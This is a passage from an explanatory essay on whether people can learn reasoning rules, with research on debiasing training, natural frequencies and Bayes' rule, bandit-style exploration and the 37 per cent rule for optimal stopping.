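Psychology students improved greatly on questions about statistics and research methods, and medical students improved substantially, but law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. On "if–then" problems, the psychology, medical and law students all improved over the two years, but the chemistry students did not. Lehman and colleagues attribute this pattern to what each subject teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence and complicated causes, while lawyers get a lot of practice with permissions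 and obligations, many of which have an "if–then" form. Chemists need little of either kind of reasoning in their early years of training.

The chemists make this study persuasive, because they should have improved too if two years of hard study made people better reasoners in general. However, the follow-up included only 18 chemists and 24 psychologists. When the researchers repeated the comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles, the chemists again showed little change. The psychologists improved only in areas such as social or clinical psychology, where first-years averaged 41 per cent on statistics and methods and third-years averaged 64 per cent. Those in areas closer to biology scored slightly worse in the third year. The researchers divided the psychologists this way after seeing that the overall gain was smaller than at Michigan, and some of the resulting groups had fewer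 than ten people, so the split needs more support.

Some formal rules are easier to teach than others. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Cheng and others on the card problem, which asks which cards could break an "if–then" rule. A whole course in logic did not improve people's answers, but a brief lesson on obligations did. People deal with obligations every day and already know how to check whether someone has broken one, while few have any use for the abstract logical rule. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the best rules to teach are those people have already partly worked out for themselves. Fong and colleagues had similarly warned that brief training may help only with problems that some untrained people already get right.

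Cost-benefit rules from economics fit this description. One is to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort that can't be recovered. Someone bored by a film should compare the rest of it with other ways to spend the evening, since the ticket money is gone either way. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett found in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life* (1990) that brief training in such rules improved people's reasoning about new problems. They also found some signs of an effect on everyday choices. This evidence is closer to everyday decisions than the baseball questions are, but it relies on people's own accounts of what they did, and someone who has just learned that leaving a bad film is rational may be more likely to remember having left one.

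### The same mathematics in an easier form

People may also understand a rule and be able to apply it the day they learn it, but forget it within weeks. How much they retain depends partly on the form in which they learn it. The clearest demonstration involves Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the 40-year-old women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and for 9.6 per cent of women without it. How likely is it that a woman who tests positive has cancer? Bayes' rule gives

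(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or a little under 8 per cent. When David Eddy put this problem to 100 doctors in the early 1980s, 95 of them put the figure at between 70 and 80 per cent.

In a group of 1,000 women, ten would have cancer, and eight of those would test positive. About 95 of the other 990 would also test positive. So 103 women would test positive and eight of them would have cancer, which is the same answer with hardly any algebra. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

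Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer built two versions of a computer tutorial. One taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule, and the other taught them to turn probabilities into natural frequencies. Both groups then solved problems stated in probabilities. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results. Immediately after the tutorial, the formula group got about 65 per cent of answers right and the natural-frequency group got 90 per cent. Five weeks later, the natural-frequency group was still at 90 per cent, while the formula group had dropped to about 20.

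Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* found a similar pattern among 113 students. Those taught Bayes's theorem did as well right after the lesson as those taught with frequencies, but solved fewer problems four weeks later.

Hoffrage and colleagues then tested whether natural frequencies also help with harder problems. They gave medical students a two-page explanation of the simple screening problem, followed by problems with two tests or with an extra "unclear" result. Students who had learned the formula solved about 20 per cent of these, and those who had learned to translate into natural frequencies solved 40 per cent. Another group, given the problems already in natural frequencies, solved between 73 and 81 per cent. This last result is less relevant to daily life, where somebody usually has to do the translation first.

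Even with natural frequencies, people get most of these problems wrong. In a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, they solved 24 per cent when the numbers came as natural frequencies and 4 per cent when they came as probabilities. The method also becomes impractical with many tests. For ten yes-or-no tests, a complete tree of the possible results has 2,048 numbers in its bottom row, too many to keep in mind. For smaller problems, it is a good model for turning an idea from computer science into something people can use, since the two tutorial groups learned the same mathematics but only one could still use it five weeks later.

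### Training people out of their biases

Much of the later research tests teaching aimed at particular mistakes, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of such teaching among students, with 10,941 participants in all. In the main analysis, which uses 41 of the studies, the teaching reduced biases by *g* = 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60 per cent of the untrained students.

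That gain is modest and may be an overestimate. Every study had an unclear or high risk of bias, and there were some signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most of the evidence concerns the tasks the teaching targeted, and Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether students make better decisions outside the classroom. The teaching hardly reduced some errors, such as judging how probable something is by how typical it looks.

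According to a University of Queensland statement (2025) about the review, covering a range of biases instead of a single one seemed to help. Feedback also seemed to help, because without it people tend to remember the times they were right.

The educational psychologist John Sweller is more pessimistic. According to EducationHQ, he holds that no teaching strategy has been shown to produce critical thinking, and that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. The hospital problem in the previous section, which many mathematicians got wrong, gives him some support. But the law of large numbers is also knowledge, and people who learned it through an example with gumballs used it on problems about cars and colleges without being experts in either. Sweller's view fits the failure of general mind-training much better than it fits these results.

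Participants in laboratory tests can usually tell that they are being tested. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, hid the connection between the training and the test. Business students in Paris could sign up for a session with a detective video game that teaches players about confirmation bias and two other biases. Players make mistakes, get feedback on how biased each decision was, and work through practice problems. Before or after their session, the students were given an unannounced case in one of their ordinary courses. In the case, modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, they had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. One chart, of past failures at different temperatures, looks inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second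 chart, of races without failures, could see that the engine was nearly certain to fail in the cold.

Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those who had. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* correctly reports this as a 19 per cent reduction in its published version, since a fall of 13.4 percentage points from 72.2 is 18.6 per cent. The abstract of the accepted manuscript incorrectly gives 29 per cent.

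This is the best evidence so far that training can change a decision when nothing prompts people to use it, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the students picked their own sessions, so the comparison was not truly random, and the trained group scored higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues allowed for those scores and for grades. The gap was larger among students who had played within a day before or after the case (50 per cent of the trained chose to race, against 86 per cent of the untrained), but there were only 50 of these students, and the trained ones had the lesson fresh in mind. The second weakness is that it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks before the case, 63 per cent chose to race. That was not significantly different from the recently trained,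 but the group was also too small to show a clear advantage over the untrained.

Experienced professionals seem to benefit too. In a 2025 experiment, analysts who assess national risks such as pandemics and floods showed less confirmation bias than students, and a single training session reduced it in both groups.

### Forecasters and workshop participants

Forecasting has the advantage that predictions can be checked against what happens. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Chang, Chen and colleagues, reported on four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events around the world. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to receive less than an hour of training, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates.

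The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent for something that then happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained ones. An 11 per cent improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18. The gain is small, but it is in accuracy about real events, which very few of the other studies measured. Every question in the tournament asked for a probability, so forecasters didn't have to recognise for themselves that statistical reasoning applied, as they would in everyday life.

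The Center for Applied Rationality has weaker evidence for its workshops. In a study published in 2015, it surveyed participants before a workshop and about a year later, and found improvements on several measures, including life satisfaction. The study had no control group. People may well sign up for a rationality workshop when life is going worse than usual, in which case most would have been doing somewhat better a year later anyway, through regression to the mean. Participants also reported their own results, after spending several days at the workshop and with reason to hope it had worked. The workshop may have helped them, but the study can't separate its effect from the ordinary ups and downs of a year.

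### How the AI ideas compare

Most of the successful lessons built on something people already half knew, and the strongest combined a general rule with worked examples. People could apply the rules in their heads or with pencil and paper. Learners did better when the situation suggested the rule, as with the pencil dropped on the menu, and the video game and the better classroom programmes gave learners feedback. None of these trials taught bandit problems, overfitting or logical induction, but each of those ideas can be checked for these features.

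Overfitting is the most promising idea to teach, because part of it is the law of large numbers under another name. A student who rejects a college after one rainy visit has fitted her opinion to a chance feature of a small sample. The trials by Fong and colleagues are therefore close to direct evidence that people can learn this part of the idea and apply it to unfamiliar subjects. The other part, that a more complicated explanation can match the past better but predict the future worse, is less intuitive. People may have no rough version of that rule to build on, since a close match with the facts usually looks like a virtue. A lesson would probably have to let them make predictions and see the ones based on complicated explanations fail.

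Bandit problems are also familiar, since most people already try a few restaurants before settling on one. The rough rule, to explore early, is easy to remember, and there are plenty of examples to teach it with. The difficulty is that people get incomplete feedback. A diner finds out how good tonight's dinner was but not how good it would have been next door, so she can explore too little for years without realizing it. She may also not recognize that choosing where to eat is a sampling problem.

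Logical induction lacks most of what made the other lessons work. People can build on some intuition, since they know what it is like to be unsure of a sum they haven't finished. But the algorithm has no steps that a person could carry out, and it doesn't come with a set of everyday cases with worked answers. A teacher could still base a lesson on the problem it addresses. Students might put a probability on whether a six-digit number is prime, look up the answer, and repeat this until their confidence matched how often they were right. They would get quicker and more exact feedback than they could for judgments about restaurants. But the lesson would draw more on the forecasting tournaments than on the theorem, and students wouldn't need to know about logical induction to do well.

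## Exploration and exploitation

In a bandit problem, the chooser wants the largest possible total reward but sees only the reward from the option she chose. Hudja and Woods (2024) point out in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* that she would have no reason to explore if she could also see the rewards she would have got from the other options.

### When to try somewhere new

One version of the restaurant problem can be solved with only school algebra. Suppose a restaurant's quality is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and a diner learns a restaurant's quality exactly in one visit. Her favourite so far scores *r*, and she has *n* dinners left, counting tonight's. If she eats at her favourite every time, her total is *n* × *r*.

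Suppose she tries one new place tonight instead, and then eats at the better of the two for the rest of her stay. She can expect ½ tonight. On each later night, there is a probability *r* that the new place turned out worse, in which case she gets *r*. Otherwise the new place is better, and its average quality is (1 + *r*)/2. Her expected score on each later night is therefore

*r*² + (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*²)/2.

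Trying the new place is worthwhile when

½ + (*n* − 1)(1 + *r*²)/2 > *nr*,

which rearranges to

(*n* − 1)*r*² − 2*nr* + *n* > 0.

For scores between 0 and 1, this holds whenever *r* is below √*n*/(√*n* + 1). This cut-off is 0.50 with one dinner left, 0.59 with two, 0.76 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred.

The calculation assumes she can try only one new restaurant, but the same cut-off is best when she can try as many as she likes. The cut-off falls every night, while the score of the best restaurant she has found never falls, so once that score is above the cut-off, it stays there and she has no reason to explore again.

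A visitor with thirty dinners ahead of her who follows this rule will try between five and six places on average and can expect a total score of about 25.1 out of a possible 30. If she settled for the first place that scored above 0.7, she could expect about 24.3, and with a cutoff of 0.5, about 22.0. The exact rule therefore improves her expected total by 14 per cent over the 0.5 cutoff, but by only 3 per cent over the 0.7 cutoff.

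### Changing one assumption at a time

The table gives the cut-off below which she should try somewhere new, first for the original problem and then with one assumption changed in each column.

| Dinners left | Original problem | All qualities may change | New place may make her ill | New place may end her stay | No going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
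| 100 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

In the "all qualities may change" column, there is a 10 per cent chance after each dinner that every restaurant's quality changes. A discovery is useful only until the next change, which comes after ten dinners on average, so a stay of a hundred dinners calls for about the same standard as a stay of ten. She should settle sooner, but search again after each change. If restaurants change one by one without her noticing, a problem computer scientists call a restless bandit, she should also occasionally revisit places she has rejected.

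The risk of a serious failure affects her choice differently depending on whether she can recover from it. Suppose each new place has a one in twenty chance of making her so ill that she loses the equivalent of ten perfect dinners. With two dinners left, she should then settle for almost any place she already knows. With a hundred left, the risk hardly matters, because she can return to a good discovery many times. But if the same one in twenty chance ends her stay altogether, she stands to lose more the longer she planned to stay. The cut-off then never rises above about 0.72, however many dinners remain. Exploring early is therefore good advice for choosing restaurants, but not for eating wild mushrooms, where a mistake can be fatal.

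The last column assumes that she can't return to a place once she has left it. This makes little difference, because a visitor who finds somewhere worse can keep looking. If she had to stay with the next place whatever it was like, she should leave her favourite only if it scored below 0.5, even with a hundred dinners left. A separate theory, which includes the 37 per cent rule, covers searches that end in one irrevocable choice.

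### Three general methods

A single visit to a restaurant in this model reveals its quality, whereas a slot machine may pay out on the first pull and then lose for an hour. The best-known exact solution for such cases is to choose the option with the highest Gittins index. To find an option's index, imagine playing that option alone and stopping whenever you like. If a reward one round later is worth δ times as much as a reward now, the index is the largest value, over all possible rules for stopping, of

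(expected discounted reward before stopping) ÷ (expected discounted number of rounds before stopping),

where a reward or round *t* steps ahead counts δ<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as one now.

In the restaurant problem with δ = 0.9, an untried restaurant has an average quality of 0.50 but an index of 0.76, the same as the cut-off with ten dinners left. The extra 0.26 is the value of what she might discover. A slot machine whose chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 has an index of only 0.70, because she learns less from one pull than from one dinner.

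Choosing the option with the highest index is optimal if the discount rate is constant, there is no fixed last round, and switching between options carries no penalty. The options must also be independent, so that you learn nothing about one by trying another, and an option must stay the same while nobody is using it. A holiday with a known last day has a fixed last round, and in a town where one family owns four of the restaurants, those four are not independent.

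A simpler method is to add a bonus for uncertainty. The usual formula, as in *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, is

score = average reward expected + β × uncertainty,

where a larger β means more exploration. In a well-known version called UCB1, the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *k*), where *t* is the number of choices so far and *k* is how often this option was one of them. Suppose someone has visited one café 20 times, with an average score of 0.70, and another twice, with an average of 0.65. The first café scores 1.26 and the second 2.41, so she should go to the second.

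In Thompson sampling, the chooser draws one plausible value for each option at random from her current beliefs about it, then picks the option with the highest draw. The less she knows about an option, the more its draws vary, so an option she knows little about sometimes gets a very high draw and is tried again.

The guarantees for these two methods concern regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. If the averages never change and the rewards stay within fixed limits, regret in the long run grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices made, and no method can improve on that rate in general. But UCB1 starts by trying every option once, so if the visitor spent a month in a town with more than thirty restaurants, she would go home without returning to any of them. Thompson sampling would serve her no better. If there were forty untried places and her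 favourite scored 0.85, the favourite would have the highest draw on fewer than one evening in 600. Both methods are much better suited to a website that shows adverts to millions of people than to a month's holiday.

### What people do without being taught

Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019) tested 49 people in a laboratory and 143 online on a simplified task similar to the restaurant problem. The best plan was to explore first and switch at most once to the best option found. People tended to stop exploring once their best reward passed a threshold, which they lowered as the end approached. However, they based the threshold on the share of choices remaining rather than the number. In the restaurant problem, a visitor halfway through a ten-night stay should try somewhere new if her favourite scores below 0.69, but halfway through a hundred-night stay the threshold should be 0.88. People who go by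 the share would use the same threshold for both stays.

Other experiments test whether people explore in order to learn, which psychologists call directed exploration, or simply choose inconsistently, which they call random exploration. In *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018), Samuel Gershman separated the two by examining the curve that shows how the probability of choosing an option rises with its apparent advantage. Random exploration flattens the curve, because choices depend less on which option looks better. Directed exploration shifts it, so that people prefer the less familiar option even when both look equally good. Gershman found both kinds of exploration in two experiments, and a model that combined them fitted the choices best.

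Directed exploration seems to take more thought. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, had 99 people play rounds of 20 choices among four options. In some rounds, they had only 0.4 seconds for each choice. In these rounds they earned slightly less, gave less attention to what they didn't know, and had 40 per cent higher odds of repeating their previous choice. Someone choosing dinner in a hurry may therefore go back to the usual place without comparing it with the alternatives.

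People may also be drawn to novelty for its own sake. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* fitted several models to two-thirds of its participants and used them to predict the choices of the rest. A novelty-seeking model predicted most people's choices better than an information-seeking one. Seeking novelty and seeking information often lead to the same choice, but a new branch of a familiar chain is novel without being very informative.

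Whether people explore too much or too little depends on the task. In a one-armed bandit, people choose between a safe option they fully understand and a single uncertain one. Hudja and Woods give the example of an oil executive who must decide how long to keep drilling. Suppose there is an even chance that the site has oil, and each month of drilling at a site with oil has a 20 per cent chance of striking it. After five dry months, the chance that the site has oil has fallen to about 25 per cent, and at some point the executive should give up for good. In experiments of this kind, people tend to give up too early.

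People choosing among several unknown options tend to explore too much. Hudja and Woods had 215 American college students repeatedly draw winning or losing tickets from two or three boxes, each with an unknown share of winners. The students explored, by picking a box that currently looked worse, more often than an optimal player would, and they found the best box less often.

But the students mostly did not explore to gain information. When two boxes looked equally good, an optimal player would nearly always choose the one they had sampled less, because they would learn more from it. In the games with two boxes, the students chose the less-sampled box less than 20 per cent of the time when it was not the one they had just used. For about three-quarters of the students, the rules that best described their choices included a bias towards the last box chosen and random choices that became more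 common when the boxes looked similar. A lesson that told these students to explore more would probably have made their results worse. They needed to explore early and to choose the options they knew least about.

### Beliefs that never get tested

A mistaken belief can persist because it stops a person from exploring. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes the "hot stove effect", in which someone wrongly concludes that an option is bad, avoids it, and so never gets the evidence that would correct her. For example, a diner who has a bad first meal at an excellent restaurant may believe for the rest of her life that it is poor. If she overrates a restaurant instead, she will go back and discover her mistake.

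Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied a learning trap caused by selective attention. Suppose packages are harmful only if they are both blue and square. Someone who has opened a few blue square ones may decide that all blue packages are harmful and avoid them. She is never hurt again, so her rule seems to work, but she misses all the round blue packages, which are harmless. In their experiments, people who saw outcomes only for the options they chose tended to focus on one feature, while those who saw all the outcomes focused on both. People kept falling into the trap despite several changes that Rich and Gureckis expected to help.

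Knowing about bandit problems might not help much here, because a bonus for uncertainty has no effect on an option the person feels sure about. She would need a habit of occasionally testing things she believes she knows. Young children seem to do more of this. In three studies with a similar trap, preschoolers and early school-aged children explored more than adults and learned the true structure better (Liquin and Gopnik, *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*).

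### A strike on the London Underground

Commuting ought to be easy to optimise, since people repeat the same journey hundreds of times. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used a strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 to check whether commuters had found their best routes. The strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the two days and forced many people to travel another way. If their usual routes had been the best available, they should all have gone back to them afterwards.

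The researchers used travel-card records from 19 January to 15 February for 18,113 regular commuters, defined as people who had used the network on every non-strike weekday morning in the period and on at least one strike day. To measure switching, they took the commuters who had made exactly the same journey every working morning before the strike and checked which of them made a different one on 14 February. Some people change routes in any fortnight, so the researchers compared commuters whose journeys the strike had disrupted with those whose journeys it had not.

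The share who switched was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher in the disrupted group, depending on how the researchers defined disruption. They think the true figure is nearer 5.4, which comes from counting everyone who used different stations during the strike. But commuters who are unusually willing to change routes are more likely both to end up in that group and to switch later. Counting people whose usual station closed avoids most of this problem and gives 2.6 points. That figure is probably too low, because the records don't show where people changed trains, so some commuters with a closed connection ended up in the comparison group.

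The disrupted commuters also shortened their journeys by about 1 per cent more than the others, or 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. If all of that saving came from an extra 5 per cent of people switching stations, each of them would have saved over six minutes, which is a lot for a daily commuter to have overlooked. Some people may instead have found a faster connection between the same two stations, which would not appear in the records as a switch.

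Trying new routes takes time and effort, so these commuters may have been right not to experiment. Larcom and colleagues tested this by assuming that the saving would last four years and valuing it with research on how much commuting reduces people's satisfaction with life. They concluded that a single day's experiment would have to cost a commuter more than £380 for not experimenting to be rational. This puts a high value on time. At £14 an hour, roughly the average take-home pay in London, the saving of about eleven and a half hours over the four years would be worth around £160, which is still far more than one slow morning costs most people. The four-year assumption is harder to defend, because the data cover only six working mornings after the strike. In the abstract of the published version, Larcom and colleagues write more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain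 the behaviour.

The other results suggest that people lacked information. In most of the comparisons, disrupted commuters were more likely to switch if they lived or worked where the Underground map distorts distances more. There were also some signs that people who had used slower lines switched more. The map doesn't show the speed of a line, so people have to discover it by travelling.

### Tossing a coin about a job

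The economist Steven Levitt studied larger decisions through a website where people who couldn't make up their minds tossed a virtual coin (*Heads or Tails*, 2016). He collected 22,511 usable tosses over about a year, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job and 1,686 about whether to end a relationship. The result of each toss was an instruction either to make the change or to leave things as they were. Levitt then surveyed people two and six months later.

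People who make a change may be happier afterwards because they differ from those who don't, for example by having better alternatives. Assigning people at random with a coin toss avoids this problem. Among those who answered the survey after two months, about 63 per cent had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. For important decisions, such as those about jobs and relationships, the figure was 56 per cent. The coin toss therefore raised the chance of an important change by about 12 percentage points.

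On important decisions, people assigned to change by the coin toss were happier six months later, on average, than those assigned to stay put. If people who are truly undecided weigh their options correctly, neither choice should leave them better off on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

His participants were far from typical. Many heard about the website through the Freakonomics podcast and blog or sites such as Reddit, and all were willing to consider letting a coin decide. The results apply to people who are already torn, so they can't be used to judge whether a contented employee should resign. Levitt also received 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six. If people who had quit their jobs and regretted it were less willing to reply, the change would look better than it was. Some participants may also have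 falsely claimed to have obeyed the coin. Levitt asked them to name a friend who could confirm what they had done, but only about 30 per cent did. In the published version, Levitt (2020) judges that the coin's influence on decisions is probably overestimated, but sees less reason to suspect a strong bias in the effect of those decisions on happiness.

Quitting a job is also only partly exploration. Someone may quit to find out what other jobs are like, or may have known for years that the job was bad but needed a prompt to leave. Being too attached to the status quo would explain the result in either case, but only the first person had undervalued information.

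Still, the commuters and the coin-tossers, like the oil executive, were choosing between something they knew well and something they did not. Laboratory experiments find that people explore too little in such choices, so "explore more" may well be good advice for decisions like these.

### Following advice and learning the idea

An algorithm can help someone explore without teaching them anything about exploration. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, had people play games of 70 choices among ten boxes with different average payoffs. Everyone played three games alone and then three more, in which most participants saw a yellow square around the box an algorithm recommended. The algorithm used an uncertainty bonus, and the researchers varied the size of that bonus between groups.

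Among the 587 people in the analysis, those who never received advice averaged 58.9 points per choice in the later games. People who received advice averaged 60.4 if the algorithm explored little, 60.8 if it explored a moderate amount and 60.0 if it explored a lot. The 60.0 average was not significantly better than the average without advice. In simulations, the algorithms scored 61 or 62 by themselves, so the group that received the best advice closed more than half the gap between unadvised people and the algorithms. The unadvised group had also improved by 1.4 points since its first three games, about as much as the advice added.

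People were much less likely to follow the algorithm that explored a lot. Bao and colleagues suggest that participants took consistency as a sign of expertise. An adviser who recommends an unfamiliar box every few turns looks less confident than one who keeps recommending the same box, even if the unfamiliar boxes provide useful information. In the version published in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) warn that such advice can make people's choices less varied, because they follow it when it supports an established pattern and ignore it when it doesn't.

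None of this shows that anyone learned the idea. The recommendations stayed on the screen until the last game, and the researchers did not test participants without them afterwards. A participant could have earned every extra point just by clicking on the yellow square.

No published trial appears to have taught people the trade-off between exploration and exploitation and then measured whether they made better decisions on their own. The closest work uses computer tutors to teach planning strategies, which is a different skill. A direct trial would not be hard to run. Researchers could teach one group to explore early and favour the options they know least about, give another group an unrelated lesson, and test both a few weeks later without mentioning that the test relates to the lesson. They would need at least two tests, one with many unknown options and one with a safe option and a single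 unknown one. People who understood the idea should explore less haphazardly in the first test and give up on the unknown option less quickly in the second, whereas people who had learned only that exploring is good would explore more in both.

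## Optimal stopping and the 37 per cent rule

People who are hiring, buying a house or marrying usually choose once, unlike a diner, who can choose again the next day and go back to the best restaurant she has found. The options they pass over may no longer be available later. Deciding when to end such a search is an optimal stopping problem. The most famous is the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot.

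### The puzzle and its solution

The classic version assumes that:

- the employer knows how many applicants there are (*n*);
- they arrive in random order;
- she can rank the applicants she has seen, but learns nothing else about how good they are;
- she can't go back to anyone she has rejected;
- interviews cost nothing;
- whoever gets an offer accepts it;
- she wants the single best applicant, and all the others are equally worthless to her.

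The solution also assumes that interviews are free and that any candidate offered the job will accept, though the standard list of assumptions in Ferguson (1989), *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, omits both.

An applicant who is worse than an earlier one can't be the best, so the employer should consider only those who are better than everyone before them. The first applicant always meets this condition, so meeting it isn't enough reason to hire someone. The employer's best plan is to reject the first *r* applicants, however good they are, and then hire the next one who is better than all of them. If no later applicant is, she hires the last one.

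To work out how often this succeeds, suppose the best applicant is in position *k*, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The employer gets that far only if the best of the previous *k* − 1 applicants was among the *r* she rejected automatically, which has a probability of *r*/(*k* − 1). Adding up the possible positions gives

P(success) = (*r*/*n*) × the sum of 1/(*k* − 1) for *k* from *r* + 1 to *n*.

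With ten applicants and *r* = 3, this is

0.3 × (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9) ≈ 0.399.

Skipping four is almost exactly as good, and skipping two or five still succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. When the employer skips three, about half of her failures happen because the best applicant was among those three, so she has to hire the tenth. In the other half, she hires someone good before the best applicant arrives.

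For a large pool, let *x* be the share of applicants she skips. The sum is then close to the natural logarithm of 1/*x*, so her chance of success is about −*x* ln *x*. This chance peaks where the slope of the curve, −ln *x* − 1, is zero. That happens at *x* = 1/*e*, or about 0.368, where *e* (about 2.718) is the base of natural logarithms. The logarithm of 1/*x* is then 1, so her chance of success is also 1/*e*. The share to skip and the chance of finding the best are therefore both about 37 per cent, even with a million applicants.

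The chance of success changes very little near its peak. An employer who skips between a quarter and a half of a large pool succeeds at least 34.7 per cent of the time, so skipping exactly 37 per cent hardly matters even when every assumption holds.

### Changing the assumptions

The assumptions matter much more. The table shows roughly how many of 100 applicants the employer should skip when one of them changes.

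| What changes | Number to skip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | Gets the best 37% of the time |
| Applicants refuse half of all offers | 25 | Gets the best 25% of the time |
| She can go back, with a 50% chance of success | 61 | Gets the best 61% of the time |
| Interviewing everyone would cost a fifth of what the best applicant is worth | 29 | Gets the best 36% of the time |
| She cares how good her choice is | 9 | Average quality of 0.91 out of 1 |
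| She knows how quality is distributed | 0 | Gets the best 58% of the time |

If applicants may refuse, the employer should start making offers earlier because she may have to make several. Christian and Griffiths (2016), in *Algorithms to Live By*, suggest starting after a quarter of the applicants if the refusal rate is 50 per cent. If she can go back to earlier applicants, she should start later, because passing over a good one is no longer final. Wiblin and Harris give a figure of 61 per cent for this case.

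Interview costs also favour stopping sooner. Under the 37 per cent rule, the employer interviews 74 of the 100 applicants on average. If *C* is the cost of interviewing everyone, as a share of what the best applicant is worth, the employer does best to reject the first *e*<sup>−1/(1−*C*)</sup> of a large pool. That share is 29 per cent when *C* is a fifth and 14 per cent when *C* is a half.

Bearden (2006), in *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs*, changed the goal. Each applicant has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the employer's reward is the quality of the person she hires. She still sees only whether each applicant is the best so far. Bearden proved that she should start accepting at about the √*n*th applicant. If *c* is the position at which she starts, the average quality of her choice is

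(2*cn* − *c*² + *c* − *n*) / (2*cn*).

With 100 applicants, this gives 0.905 if she skips nine and 0.802 if she skips 37. The 37 per cent rule does worse because more than a third of the time it leaves her with the last applicant, who is only average. Skipping nine reduces that risk to 9 per cent. It also lowers her chance of getting the very best applicant from 37 to 22 per cent, but for most people that is a good trade.

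An employer who doesn't know the number of applicants is less likely to choose the best one. If she knows only that there are between one and 100, she can still choose the best about 20 per cent of the time, according to *Knowing When to Stop* (Hill, 2009).

The most useful thing the employer can know is how each applicant compares with all such people. John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller solved this version in 1966. If the first of ten applicants is in the top 8 per cent, she should make an offer immediately, and she should lower her standard as fewer applicants remain. She then gets the best of the ten 61 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when she has only rankings. Partial knowledge helps less. *Bounds in Secretary Problems* describes a case in which she knows how widely the scores are spread but not how high they are, and her chance of getting the best applicant approaches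 44 per cent as the pool grows.

Knowledge also helps if she cares about quality. Leo Moser showed in 1956 that she should then accept anyone better than she can expect to get by carrying on. With one applicant left, that expectation is 0.5. If it is *E* with some number left, it is (1 + *E*²)/2 with one more. Repeating the calculation gives 0.86 for a pool of ten. With rankings only, she would average 0.725 by skipping three applicants and 0.733 by skipping two. So in a small pool, knowing what quality to expect improves her result far more than finding the best cut-off does.

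### How a puzzle became dating advice

Courtship was one of the problem's earliest settings. According to Ferguson, the American mathematician Merrill Flood recalled presenting it as the "fiancé problem" at a conference in January 1950. It first appeared in print in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in February 1960, as a game in which one player writes numbers on slips of paper and the other turns them over one by one, trying to stop at the largest.

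That game fits the theory unusually well. Hill describes how John Elton, who later became a mathematician, played it for money in the US Air Force. His fellow airmen wrote 100 numbers, and Elton paid one dollar when he lost and collected ten when he stopped at the highest. At a success rate of 37 per cent, he would have made about three dollars a game. As the theory assumes, second place was worth nothing to him, and he had little idea what a high number would look like because his opponents could write any numbers they liked.

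Michael Trick, later a professor of operations research, applied the rule to his search for a wife when he was a graduate student. According to Christian and Griffiths, he assumed the search would run from age 18 to 40, which put the end of the first 37 per cent at 26.1 years. He was that age and was seeing a woman he preferred to everyone he had dated before, so he proposed, but she turned him down.

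Christian used the same ages in a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2016). NPR and Slate had published versions of the advice in 2014, the Washington Post published one in February 2016, and Business Insider ran a headline that November giving 26 as the perfect age to marry. Quartz's *Swipe left 37 times* applied the rule to dating apps, suggesting that readers set aside 100 Tinder profiles, reject the first 37 and pick the next one that beats them all. It mentions that the original problem is all or nothing and that the perfect partner might be among the first 37. But a Tinder user can like several profiles and keep looking, so choosing one does not end the search.

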